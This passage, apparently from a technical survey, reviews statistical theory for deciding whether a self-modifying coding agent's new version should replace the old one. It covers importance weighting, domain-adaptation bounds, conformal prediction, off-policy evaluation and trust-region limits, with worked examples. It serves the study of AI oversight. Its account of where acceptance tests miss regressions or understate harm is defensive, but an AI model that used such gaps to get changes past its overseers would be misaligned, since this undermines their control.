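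Li and colleagues' main experiment simulates a lender that approves some applications automatically and sends the rest to a human. The loss counts automatic approvals of people who later fell seriously behind on payments. The applicants came from a public data set, sampled so that half had fallen seriously behind. Simulated applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get approved. The risk limit was 0.3, with $\Delta\alpha = 0.082$, $\delta = 0.1$ and 2,000 applicants per round, and the sensitivity was at most 1.38. When $\tau$ was at least as large as the sensitivity, the final risk stayed within the limit, as the theorem requires. Larger values of $\tau$ meant smaller steps and more rounds. The risk also stayed within the limit for some values of $\tau$ below 1.38, including 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, which suggests that the allowance is larger than necessary in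 this case.

The experiment confirms that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but it can't show how often they hold. Li and colleagues could calculate the sensitivity because they wrote the rule for how applicants responded. They also computed the confidence width from the central limit theorem, which is only approximate for a finite sample. They needed 10,000 applicants per round in a second experiment, which limited the average of the worst 10% of losses.

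The rule also controls the level of risk but doesn't show that each version is better than the last. It requires a single adjustable parameter that is safe at one extreme. Most edits to an agent's prompt or code don't have one, but some deployment settings do. For example, a company could let a coding agent merge its own changes without review only above a certain confidence score. It could start with the threshold so high that nothing qualifies, then lower it in steps while watching how developers change the work they send.

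## Covariate shift: theory of carrying old test results to new tasks

The allowances in performative prediction guard against the worst change that a new model could cause in the data. An operator who knows which tasks will become more common can do better by reusing the old test results and weighting each one by how often such tasks will come up. Statisticians developed this method for covariate shift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcomes stays the same.

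For an agent, the input $x$ is a task and the outcome $y$ is the agent's score on it. Under covariate shift, then, the agent's chance of solving any given task stays the same. The earlier move from 20% to 60% hard tasks was a covariate shift.

### Weighting the old results

Let $p_{old}(x)$ be the probability of task $x$ in the old test data and $p_{new}(x)$ its probability in the new work. The importance-weighted estimate of an agent's score on the new work, from $n$ old tests, is

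$$\hat S_{new} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,y_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{new}(x)}{p_{old}(x)}.$$

A task that appears with probability $p_{old}(x)$ and is weighted by $w(x)$ has an expected weight of $p_{old}(x)\,w(x) = p_{new}(x)$ in the average, which matches its probability among the new tasks. The estimate is therefore right on average if the weights are finite and correct.

The weights go back to Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which dealt with sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or conditions observed differ from the whole population. The paper shows that, for fitting a model to a large sample, the density ratio is the best weight if the family of models doesn't contain the truth, but equal weights are best if it does. The exception for equal weights doesn't extend to test scores.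 A flexible enough model may learn the right answer for every input from unweighted data, but the average score of an imperfect agent still depends on which tasks come up.

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the weights to test scores. Cross-validation means repeatedly setting aside part of the data, training on the rest and measuring the error on the part set aside. Sugiyama and colleagues multiply each of these errors by its weight and prove that the result is almost unbiased for any loss and any training method.

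One of their simulations resembles an acceptance test. They fitted straight lines to a curve, using 150 training points centred on 1, and then predicted values at points centred on 2. A tuning parameter with eleven possible values determined how strongly the fit favoured the region of the new points. Ordinary cross-validation measured error accurately in the old region, but over 1,000 repetitions the parameter values it chose gave an average error of 0.356 on the new points. Weighted cross-validation reduced this to 0.077, close to the 0.069 achieved by the best possible choices.

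### What weighting costs

Weighting makes an estimate noisier because a few heavily weighted tests dominate it. The effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If every test result has the same variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average has variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$, the same as an unweighted average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ tests. With equal weights, $n_{\text{eff}} = n$. The table applies the formula to 500 old tests when 60% of the new tasks will be hard.

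| Hard tasks among the 500 old tests | Weight of a hard task | Weight of an easy task | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (20%) | 3 | 0.5 | 250 |
| 10 (2%) | 30 | 0.41 | 27.5 |
| 0 | none exists | 0.4 | no valid estimate |

Candidate B passed its test by 0.02 but was 0.04 worse than the incumbent on the new mix. With 100 hard tasks in the old data, the weighted estimate of its gain would be centred on the true −0.04, with a standard error of about 0.037 if the two agents' successes are independent. An estimate near −0.04 would then be reason to doubt the upgrade, but not enough to reject it. With ten hard tasks, the standard error would be about 0.115, and the estimate could easily be positive.

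The simulation by Sugiyama and colleagues had an even smaller effective sample. Applying the formula to its two distributions gives an effective sample size of only about 10 for the 150 points. Weighting still succeeded because the good and bad choices had very different errors, roughly 0.08 and 0.36. Acceptance tests for agents often have to detect gains of a few percentage points, which requires far more data.

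Weighting can't help if the old data contain no hard tasks. It requires overlap, meaning that everything the candidate will meet had some chance of appearing in the old data. The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem here, because all 500 tests are easy and have the same weight, so the formula returns 500. Checking the average weight does reveal it. Correct weights should average about 1, but these average 0.4 because 60% of the new work has no counterpart among the old tests.

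Real tasks aren't labeled "easy" or "hard". Sugiyama and colleagues could estimate densities for a single number, but nobody can write down the probability of a particular bug report in a repository. In practice, an operator would sort tasks into categories and weight each category. This corrects the mix of categories but misses any change within them.

### The weights come too late

The numerator of each weight is the probability of a task in the candidate's induced distribution, which doesn't exist until the candidate is in service. But the acceptance test requires the weights before then, because its result determines whether the candidate enters service.

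Other uses of the method avoid this circle. A survey statistician can often look up the make-up of the population in a census. Sugiyama and colleagues assume in their theory that the ratio is known. When they repeated the simulation without knowing it, they estimated the new density from 100 unlabelled test inputs, and the errors rose only slightly. An operator could copy them by giving the candidate a small share of the traffic and recording which tasks arrive. Nobody would have to score these tasks, because the old results, suitably weighted, would supply both agents' scores. But the recorded mix is right only if the trial users have already reacted as all users eventually will.

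Without a trial, the operator can still calculate the weighted gain for a range of mixes and see where it changes sign, which for candidate B was at one-third hard tasks. The operator cannot tell from the test data whether the mix will go past that point, because that depends on users.

### The total-variation bound

Some guarantees need no weights, only a limit on how far the distribution moves. Let $g(x)$ be the candidate's expected score on task $x$ minus the incumbent's. Its average over the incumbent's tasks is the old-task gain, and its average over the candidate's tasks is the new-task gain. Scores run from 0 to 1, so $g$ lies between −1 and 1. In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from tasks that only the candidate solves to tasks that only the incumbent solves, and each unit of it then lowers the average by 2. Hence

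$$\text{new-task gain} \;\ge\; \text{old-task gain} - 2\,TV(D_I, D_C),$$

where $TV$ is the total variation distance.

This leaves small gains almost unprotected. A measured gain of 0.02 is safe only up to a distance of 0.01, meaning that one task in a hundred has changed. A gain of 0.08 is safe up to a distance of 0.04. These figures assume that the old-task gain is known exactly, but the test only estimates it.

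The bound is often very loose. A move from 20% to 60% hard tasks is a distance of 0.4, so the bound allows the gain to fall by 0.8, but B's gain fell by only 0.06. A sharper version replaces the factor 2 with the difference between the largest and smallest values of $g$. For B, $g$ is 0.05 on easy tasks and −0.10 on hard ones, a difference of 0.15, and $0.15 \times 0.4$ is 0.06, exactly the fall in B's gain. A modification that changes the agent's chances only slightly on every task therefore keeps most of its gain even when the mix changes a lot. Old tests can show that a modification's effects are this small only for the tasks they contain, and $g$ could be −1 on a kind of task that nobody has tested.

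### The domain-adaptation bound

Total variation distance has another drawback, which researchers met when they asked how a classifier trained on one kind of data would do on another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that has learned from many people's email and now has to serve a new user. They define a domain as a distribution $D$ of inputs together with a function $f$ that gives the correct label for each input. The filter was trained in a source domain $S$ and will be used in a target domain $T$. Their opening bound on the target error of a classifier $h$ is

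$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\big\}.$$

Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the error on source data, and $d_1$ is twice the total variation distance. The last term measures how much the correct labels differ between the two domains, and is zero under covariate shift. If we treat an unsolved task as an error, candidate B has a source error of 0.20 and the distance term is 0.80. Its true target error is 0.50, but the bound is 0.20 + 0.80 = 1, which every error rate satisfies.

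Ben-David and colleagues object to $d_1$ because no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions. It also takes every possible set of inputs into account, including sets that have nothing to do with the mistakes of any classifier under consideration. They therefore fix a class $H$ of classifiers and look only at sets of inputs on which two members of $H$ disagree. Twice the largest difference in probability that the two domains give to any such set is the divergence $d_{H\Delta H}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in $H$ then satisfies

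$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\,\hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

The hat means that the divergence is estimated from $m'$ unlabelled inputs per domain. The better a classifier can be trained to tell old inputs from new ones, the further apart the domains are by this type of divergence. An operator could train such a classifier on logs of user requests. The square root allows for sampling error in the estimate. It contains the VC dimension $d$ of $H$, a measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of inputs that members of $H$ can label in every possible way. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single member of $H$ achieves. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $H$ does well in both domains, and good results in the source are a poor guide to the target.

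The formula isn't much use for approving small upgrades. Even for a simple class with $d = 10$, the square-root term (including its factor of 4) is about 0.57 with 10,000 unlabelled inputs per domain at 95% confidence. With a million inputs per domain, it is still about 0.07, nearly as large as candidate A's gain. Measuring $\lambda$ requires labels from the target domain. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on error, but comparing two agents requires a lower bound on the incumbent's error as well.

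### Impossibility results

Some of this slack would remain even with better mathematics. Suppose the old tests contain no hard tasks. Candidate B might solve every hard task or none of them, and the old results would be the same. Covariate shift holds in both cases. Any rule that uses only those results and a list of the new tasks must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

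So it is not enough to assume that scores on given tasks stay fixed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which further assumptions a learner needs when it has labelled training data but only unlabelled data from the target domain. Two of the candidate assumptions correspond to terms of the bound above: a small distance between the input distributions, and the existence of a classifier with low error in both domains.

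Even under strong assumptions, a learner may need an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* considers problems in which the source and target are closely related and some member of a small class of predictors makes no errors on the target. The total sample needed still grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, and for a coding agent that number is practically unlimited. Most of the sample can consist of unlabelled target inputs, which are often much easier to obtain than labelled ones. For a self-modifying agent, however, these inputs are the tasks that users send to the candidate, so they too are unavailable when the decision is made.

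### Feedback covariate shift

Ordinary covariate shift theory assumes that the new distribution doesn't depend on which data happened to be in the old sample. Self-modification breaks this assumption, because the agent wrote the candidate in response to the incumbent's failures on particular old tasks. Different failures would have led to a different edit, and perhaps to different tasks afterwards. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this feedback covariate shift. The test inputs depend on the model fitted to the training data, but the relation between input and outcome stays fixed.

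The main example is protein design. An engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, fits a model, and uses the model to propose brighter ones. How a protein is chosen doesn't change its brightness. But the proposals are chosen for their high predicted brightness, so they include some proteins whose brightness the model overestimates.

Fannjiang and colleagues handle this with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible outcomes instead of a single guess and guarantees that the set contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method measures how strange each data point is, for instance by the distance between the model's prediction and the actual outcome. For a new input, it tries each possible outcome and keeps those that would not make the new point stranger than 90% of the data. The guarantee holds if new and old points come from the same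 distribution, because the new point is then equally likely to have any rank in strangeness. With errors from 99 old points that the model wasn't trained on, the 90% set is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error.

Under feedback covariate shift, the new point is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking, so the method weights the places. To weight an old point, the method imagines swapping it with the new point, so that the new point and the outcome being tried are in the training data instead. The weight is the probability that the design procedure would then propose the old point, divided by the old point's probability under the original sampling. The new point gets its weight in the same way. An outcome stays in the set if its strangeness is at or below the weighted 90th percentile. Fannjiang and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee for any model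 and any number of training points, again provided that the overlap condition holds.

They tested a version of it on proteins that form the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. From about 8.5 million labelled sequences, they set aside a million and trained a neural network on the rest to predict how well a sequence packages the virus's genetic payload. A parameter ranging from 1 to 7 controlled how strongly the designs favoured high predictions. For each setting, they used 10,000 of the reserved sequences to compute the sets. The sets contained the true value very close to 90% of the time at every setting. Almost all were finite at settings up to 4, but at 7 more than 17% were infinite and so excluded nothing.

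Another of their experiments, on red fluorescent proteins, more closely resembles an acceptance decision. A parameter controlled how strongly the designs favoured high predictions. As it increased, the average predicted brightness kept rising. The share of designs whose whole interval lay above the brightness of an existing protein also rose at first, but fell once the parameter passed 2. Someone who required a demonstrated improvement over the existing protein would therefore have stopped increasing the parameter, even though choosing by predicted brightness would have meant continuing.

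A simpler way to deal with the dependence on old data is to use calibration data that played no part in training the model. Those data are independent of the new inputs, so ordinary covariate-shift weights are enough. The virus experiment used this approach. For an agent, it means testing on tasks that whoever wrote the modification never saw, which is also the remedy for overfitting. Weights are still needed to correct for the shift in tasks.

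Self-modifying agents go through the loop many times. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to an algorithm that repeatedly picks a data point and learns from it. The paper shows that, in principle, valid weights exist for any joint distribution of the data that has a density. Calculating them exactly can mean summing over every possible order of the data points, so the practical version accounts for only the last few steps. In a protein experiment with 32 initial points and five design steps, repeated 1,000 times, the single-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues fell below its target at the second, third and fourth steps. A version that accounted for the last two steps stayed above the target throughout.

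The drawback was again wider intervals, some of them infinite when Prinster and colleagues used a neural network. In separate experiments, they capped the algorithm's probability of picking any one point. The infinite intervals disappeared and coverage held up over 70 steps, although the model's error sometimes fell more slowly at the start. They describe an underlying conflict between the change that control involves and the consistency that statistics requires.

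Both methods avoid the circularity because the designer sets the probabilities of selecting new proteins or data points, and therefore knows the weights before any new measurement. The operator of a coding agent has no such control over what users send. The agent's probabilities for its own actions are known, however, and both off-policy evaluation and a related method called conformal policy control use them to weight whole sequences of actions. The guarantee also differs from the one an acceptance test needs, because it covers individual outcomes, averaged over all inputs, rather than whether the candidate's mean score is higher than the incumbent's.

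### When the same task gets a different score

All these weights correct for changes in which tasks arrive, but not for changes the agent's modification makes to the score that a given piece of work receives. In the coin example from performative prediction, the feature $X$ has the same distribution under every model, and only the chance of heads for a given $X$ depends on the forecast. Every importance weight is therefore 1, so weighting leaves the misleading test score unchanged.

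An agent can cause this by changing how users judge its work. Suppose a modification makes a coding agent attach tests to every patch. After a few weeks, developers may start to reject patches without tests, including ones they would have merged before. The incumbent's record of accepted patches then overstates how well it would do now, and the candidate's old ratings may also be out of date. Automated grading avoids this because a fixed test suite always applies the same standard, but the suite may end up measuring something developers no longer care about.

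The assumption can also fail because the description of a task leaves something out. The request "Fix the login bug" may be worded the same before and after the change but later refer to a messier repository, perhaps one that the agent has edited for months. If the log holds only the request, the same input now has a lower chance of success. If the log also recorded the state of the repository, this would count as a change of inputs, and weights could correct for it.

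An operator can check for both problems once the candidate is in use. The new mix of tasks is then known, so the operator can reweight the old results to match it and forecast the candidate's score. For B with 60% hard tasks, the forecast would be about 0.50. If B scores 0.42 on 500 new tasks, the gap is more than twice the combined standard error of about 0.03, so the change in mix probably doesn't explain it. The operator could then ask current users to rate some stored outputs from before the change, which would help show whether the work has become harder or the judges stricter.

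## Off-policy evaluation: theory of judging a changed policy from old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of what one policy did to estimate how well another would perform. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment. A randomised trial may be slow, expensive or unethical, but the hospital already has records of patients who received the standard treatment. For a self-modifying agent, the incumbent's logs correspond to the hospital's records, and the candidate's policy corresponds to the new treatment.

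An operator can often calculate the weights for off-policy evaluation before adopting a change, because they depend on how likely each policy is to take each action. Covariate-shift weights depend on which tasks users will send, which nobody knows before adoption. Off-policy evaluation is most useful where a live test is risky, as with an agent that changes production databases, or where the log contains reactions from real people that no sandbox could reproduce. If the operator can safely run the candidate on the same tasks, a live test usually gives a more precise estimate from the same number of runs.

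### Reweighting whole runs

A run $\tau$ starts with a task $z$ and then alternates between actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$, such as the output of a tool. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has seen before its action at step $t$. Under policy $\pi$, a run of $H$ steps has probability

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(z)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The factors $p(z)$ and $P(o_t \mid h_t,a_t)$ describe how often the task arrives and how the environment responds. They are unknown, but if they are the same for both agents, they cancel when we divide the candidate's probability by the incumbent's. The weight of a run is therefore

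$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_C(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_I(a_t \mid h_t)},$$

and the importance-sampling estimate of the candidate's value from $n$ old runs with rewards $R(\tau_i)$ is

$$\hat V_C = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i).$$

Suppose a coding agent starts each task either by running the tests or by reading the code. The incumbent does each half the time, while the candidate runs the tests first 90% of the time. Maintainers merge 80% of the patches from runs that start with the tests and 50% of the others, so the incumbent's average is 0.65. The weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for runs that start with the tests and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the others, and the weighted average is 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.77. If the two agents behave alike after the first step, this is the candidate's true success rate, which the operator has found without running the candidate.

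*InterQ-RL* (2026) gives the same ratio for language-model agents, as a product over the tokens (pieces of text) that the model generated. Tool output contributes no factor of its own, but it stays in the context and can affect the probabilities of later tokens. If a modification changes only the prompt, an operator with access to the model's token probabilities can run the old logs through the model with the new prompt and see how likely each recorded token would have been.

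The logs have to contain everything that influenced both the incumbent's choices and the outcome. Taufiq describes how this requirement fails in medicine, where a doctor may choose a treatment because of something the records omit. A program's inputs are easier to save in full, but a log that leaves out the agent's memory file could create the same problem.

### Why long tasks use up the records

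Each step multiplies the weight by another ratio, so over a long run the weights become extremely uneven. In the example, the mean squared weight for one decision is

$$0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64.$$

If the agent faces the same kind of choice at every step, the mean squared weight after $H$ steps is $1.64^H$. The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by this mean. The table compares the change from 50% to 90% with a smaller one, from 50% to 55%, which has a mean squared weight of 1.01 per step.

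| Steps | Mean squared weight, 50% to 90% | What 10,000 records are worth | Mean squared weight, 50% to 55% | What 10,000 records are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 6,098 | 1.01 | 9,901 |
| 10 | 141 | 71 | 1.10 | 9,053 |
| 20 | about 20,000 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 8,195 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10²¹ | practically nothing | 2.70 | 3,697 |

This happens because the incumbent rarely does what the candidate usually does. In a 20-step task, about two-thirds of the candidate's runs choose the first action at least 18 times, but only about one in 5,000 of the incumbent's runs do. A log of 1,000 incumbent runs will probably contain no such runs, in which case the estimate leaves out about two-thirds of the candidate's behaviour. The estimator is still right on average over all possible logs, but only because rare logs give enormous overestimates.

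*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave this problem its usual name, the curse of horizon. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the mean squared error can grow at least as fast as $2^H$. A common way to steady the estimate is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, but the paper shows that reducing the error by a constant can still take on the order of $2^H$ runs.

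The problem is worse for language-model agents because a run may contain thousands of tokens, each with its own ratio. Two prompts can lead a model to do the same thing in different words, and the difference in wording will affect the importance weights as if it were a difference in behaviour. An operator could instead compute the probabilities of whole actions, such as "run the tests", but this requires adding up the probabilities of every way of writing the command.

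Several methods try to avoid the long product. One weights each reward only by the actions that came before it, because later actions cannot have caused it. This doesn't help an agent whose only reward is a pass or fail at the end. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* replaces the product with a single ratio for each state, which is how often the candidate visits that state compared with the incumbent. That ratio is hard to estimate from old data, and a coding agent rarely visits the same state twice because its state includes everything in its context. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that neither method always reduces the variance in tasks of finite length, but it identifies conditions under which the improvement is exponential.

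### Predicting the missing outcomes

Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts the reward. For a single decision in context $x_i$, let $\hat q(x_i,a)$ be the predicted reward of action $a$. The estimate is

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sum_a \pi_C(a\mid x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w_i\big(R_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the model's prediction for the candidate, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on the old records. If the model in the example predicts merge rates of 75% and 55% instead of 80% and 50%, the first term is 0.73. The weighted errors add 0.04, giving the correct 0.77. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right.

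Good predictions make the estimate less noisy because the weights then multiply small prediction errors instead of whole rewards. But the weights don't change, and Taufiq notes that the variance is still high when the two policies differ greatly.

Another approach uses no weights. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) trains a model of the environment on old runs and simulates the candidate inside it. This removes the exponential growth in variance, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts situations that the incumbent seldom reached, where it had the least training data.

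### Edits that remove overlap

Adding a tool is a common harness edit, and importance sampling can't evaluate it. The incumbent had zero probability of calling a tool it didn't have, which violates the overlap condition, so reweighting its records can't estimate how the agent performs when it uses the tool.

If the candidate uses the new tool in 40% of its runs, the old logs can represent only the other 60%. The correct weights average 0.6 instead of 1, and the estimate counts every run with the new tool as earning zero reward. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* that missing overlap leads to an underestimate. An acceptance test based on rewards would therefore tend to reject even an excellent new tool. If the score measures harm instead, the same underestimate makes the candidate look safer than it is.

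Some edits only appear to cause this problem. If a modification shortens error logs before the model reads them, the candidate sees text that the incumbent never saw. But an operator who saved the full logs can shorten them in the same way and calculate the candidate's action probabilities from the result. By contrast, if an incumbent always chooses its most probable action, its logs contain no alternatives, so any edit that changes one of its choices leads to an action the logs don't cover in that situation.

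### The performance-difference identity

In a task with many steps, improving individual decisions doesn't guarantee a better result, because the decisions also determine which situations come next. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) gives an identity that describes this exactly and credits it to *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002).

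Let $V_I(s)$ be the total reward that the incumbent can expect from state $s$ onwards, where the state is everything relevant to what happens next. Rewards $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ as much as immediate ones, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Let $Q_I(s,a)$ be the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ now and the incumbent makes every later choice. The advantage, $A_I(s,a) = Q_I(s,a) - V_I(s)$, is what that one action gains. If $J$ is a policy's expected total reward from the start of a task, then

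$$J(\pi_C) - J(\pi_I) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_C}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_C}\big[A_I(s,a)\big],$$

where $d_C$ is the share of discounted time that the candidate spends in each state.

To see why, we can add up the advantages along a run of the candidate. On average, each step's advantage equals the reward at that step, plus $\gamma V_I$ of the next state, minus $V_I$ of the current one. When we discount and sum these advantages, every intermediate $V_I$ cancels. This leaves the candidate's total discounted reward minus $V_I$ of the starting state, which is what the incumbent would have earned on average.

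The expectation is taken over the states the candidate visits, but the incumbent's records contain the states the incumbent visited. Kakade and Langford define the policy advantage as the same average taken over the incumbent's states. A test estimates the policy advantage if it takes situations from old logs and checks whether the candidate would choose a better next action in each.

The difference can reverse the verdict. Suppose that an agent can either patch a bug directly, which succeeds 70% of the time, or first reorganise the module. The incumbent reorganises in only 1% of cases, but then works carefully and succeeds 80% of the time, so its average is 0.701. The candidate always reorganises and then works carelessly, with a success rate of 50%. Ignoring discounting, we get:

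| Decision | Candidate's advantage | How often the incumbent faces it | How often the candidate faces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to reorganise | +0.099 | 100% | 100% |
| How to work afterwards | −0.300 | 1% | 100% |
| Sum weighted by frequency | | +0.096 | −0.201 |

On the incumbent's states, the candidate appears to gain almost ten percentage points, but it loses twenty. The records show that reorganising helps when the incumbent finishes the job. The candidate's weakness also appears in the records, but with a weight of only 1%.

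An agent can also lose the data it needs to keep improving. Kakade and Langford describe a two-state problem in which a standard learning method gets better at staying in one state and so visits the other less and less. The share of time spent in the second state drops from 20% to as little as one in ten million, and progress almost stops because the agent has to visit that state to learn what to do there. Their remedy assumes that the learner can start runs from a wider range of states. For a coding agent, that could mean saving snapshots of unusual repositories and starting some tests from them.

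### How small a change the theory can certify

If the candidate's policy is close enough to the incumbent's, the two agents visit nearly the same states and the policy advantage is a good guide to the change in reward. Kakade and Langford therefore mix the policies, so that at each decision the agent follows the new one with probability $\alpha$ and the old one otherwise. For rewards between 0 and $R$ and a positive policy advantage $\mathbb{A}$, they prove that setting $\alpha = (1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ improves the average reward by at least $\mathbb{A}^2/8R$.

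With $R = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a generous policy advantage of 0.1, the permitted step lets the agent use the new policy for only one decision in 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. When Thomas and colleagues tried this method on a small grid world, it needed more runs than their plots covered to make a single change.

Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest total variation distance between the two agents' action probabilities in any state, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute advantage of any action. Then

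$$J(\pi_C) - J(\pi_I) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_I}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_C}\big[A_I(s,a)\big] \;-\; \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

The first term is the gain measured on the incumbent's states, and the second is an allowance for the change of states.

We can calculate the largest change for which this bound could ever certify an improvement. The incumbent's own average advantage is zero in every state, so moving its action probabilities by $\alpha$ can raise the average to at most $2\alpha\epsilon$. The first term is therefore at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For the bound to be positive, this has to exceed the allowance, which requires

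$$\alpha < \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the agent look about 100 steps ahead, the limit is 0.00505, so the bound can certify a gain only if the candidate's action probabilities differ from the incumbent's by less than about 0.5% in total variation at every state. A change from 50% to 90% is a distance of 0.4, about 80 times the limit. The size of the advantages cancels out, so even a large improvement on old states doesn't relax the limit.

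Because the bound is a worst case, a candidate that exceeds the limit may still be much better. Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that following the theory would lead to very small changes. Their practical algorithm allows bigger ones by limiting the average difference between the policies instead of the largest. On simulated robots and Atari games, the policy usually improved from one update to the next, but the theorem no longer guaranteed that it would.

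For language models the limits are even stricter if each token counts as a step. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a version without discounting, in which the number of tokens plays the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) works through an answer of 4,096 tokens with a very small difference between the policies at each token. The classical bound on the error is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. The paper's new bounds are far tighter, and it presents them as the first useful guarantees for long outputs, but the best of them in this case is still 8.2.

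Li, Liu and colleagues also show that a small average difference between two policies does not imply a small maximum difference, because the policies may differ sharply in one rare context. Harness edits often produce this kind of difference. For example, a rule for handling failed database migrations completely changes what an agent does after such a failure but leaves most of its behaviour unchanged.

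### Small errors that compound

Agents that train on records of good runs face the same problem. In imitation learning, a learner copies an expert's actions. Its error rate on the expert's records can be a poor acceptance test, because a mistake can take the learner to a state the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow.

In the worst case, the learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each of the expert's states, and after its first mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can come at any of the task's $T$ steps, and an early one makes nearly all of them wrong. For small $\epsilon$, the expected number of wrong steps is about $\epsilon T^2/2$, compared with $\epsilon T$ if mistakes did not affect later steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a task of 100 steps has an average of about 4.9 wrong steps instead of 0.1. Doubling the length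 to 200 steps raises the average to about 18.8.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a repair called DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner acts, at first with the expert taking some of the decisions. The expert then labels the states that came up with the action it would have taken. The learner trains on these labels together with all earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. The training data thus come to include the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. The method outperformed earlier ones at steering in a 3D racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

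A team that trains a coding agent on a stronger model's successful runs could also let the new agent work, then ask the stronger model what to do at the points where the new agent got stuck. This takes more work than reusing old logs, because somebody has to run each new version and label the results. It also works only if the agent can recover from its mistake, which it can't if it has deleted the only copy of a database.

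### A test that can decline to answer

Thomas and colleagues let a policy move as far as the records can support, rather than bounding the step size. The user chooses a minimum performance $\rho_-$ and an error probability $\delta$, and the algorithm guarantees that the probability of returning a policy worse than $\rho_-$ is at most $\delta$. Setting $\rho_-$ to the current policy's performance makes this an acceptance test.

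The algorithm uses a fifth of the old runs as a training set to choose one candidate. It then applies the sequence weights to the remaining runs to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound is at least $\rho_-$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the incumbent stays in place. Testing only one candidate matters because each extra candidate would have its own chance of passing by luck.

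Thomas and colleagues offer three ways to calculate the lower bound. The strictest cuts off very large weighted rewards and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. This can only lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid. The other two, a t-test and a bootstrap (which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty), need fewer runs but depend on approximations. In 100,000 simulated trials with a heavy-tailed distribution and a target error rate of 5%, the strict bound never exceeded the true mean, while the bootstrap bound exceeded it close to 5% of the time at all sample sizes from 20 to 2,000.

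"No Solution Found" can mean that the candidate is worse or that the records contain too little data about it. In the example of the agent that runs the tests first, the candidate's true score is 0.77 and the incumbent's is 0.65. With one such decision per task and 134 test runs, the candidate would pass a t-test at 95% confidence about half the time. With ten such decisions per task, the same pass rate would require well over 10,000 test runs. A candidate that adds a new tool would probably fail at any sample size, since the missing runs count as zero.

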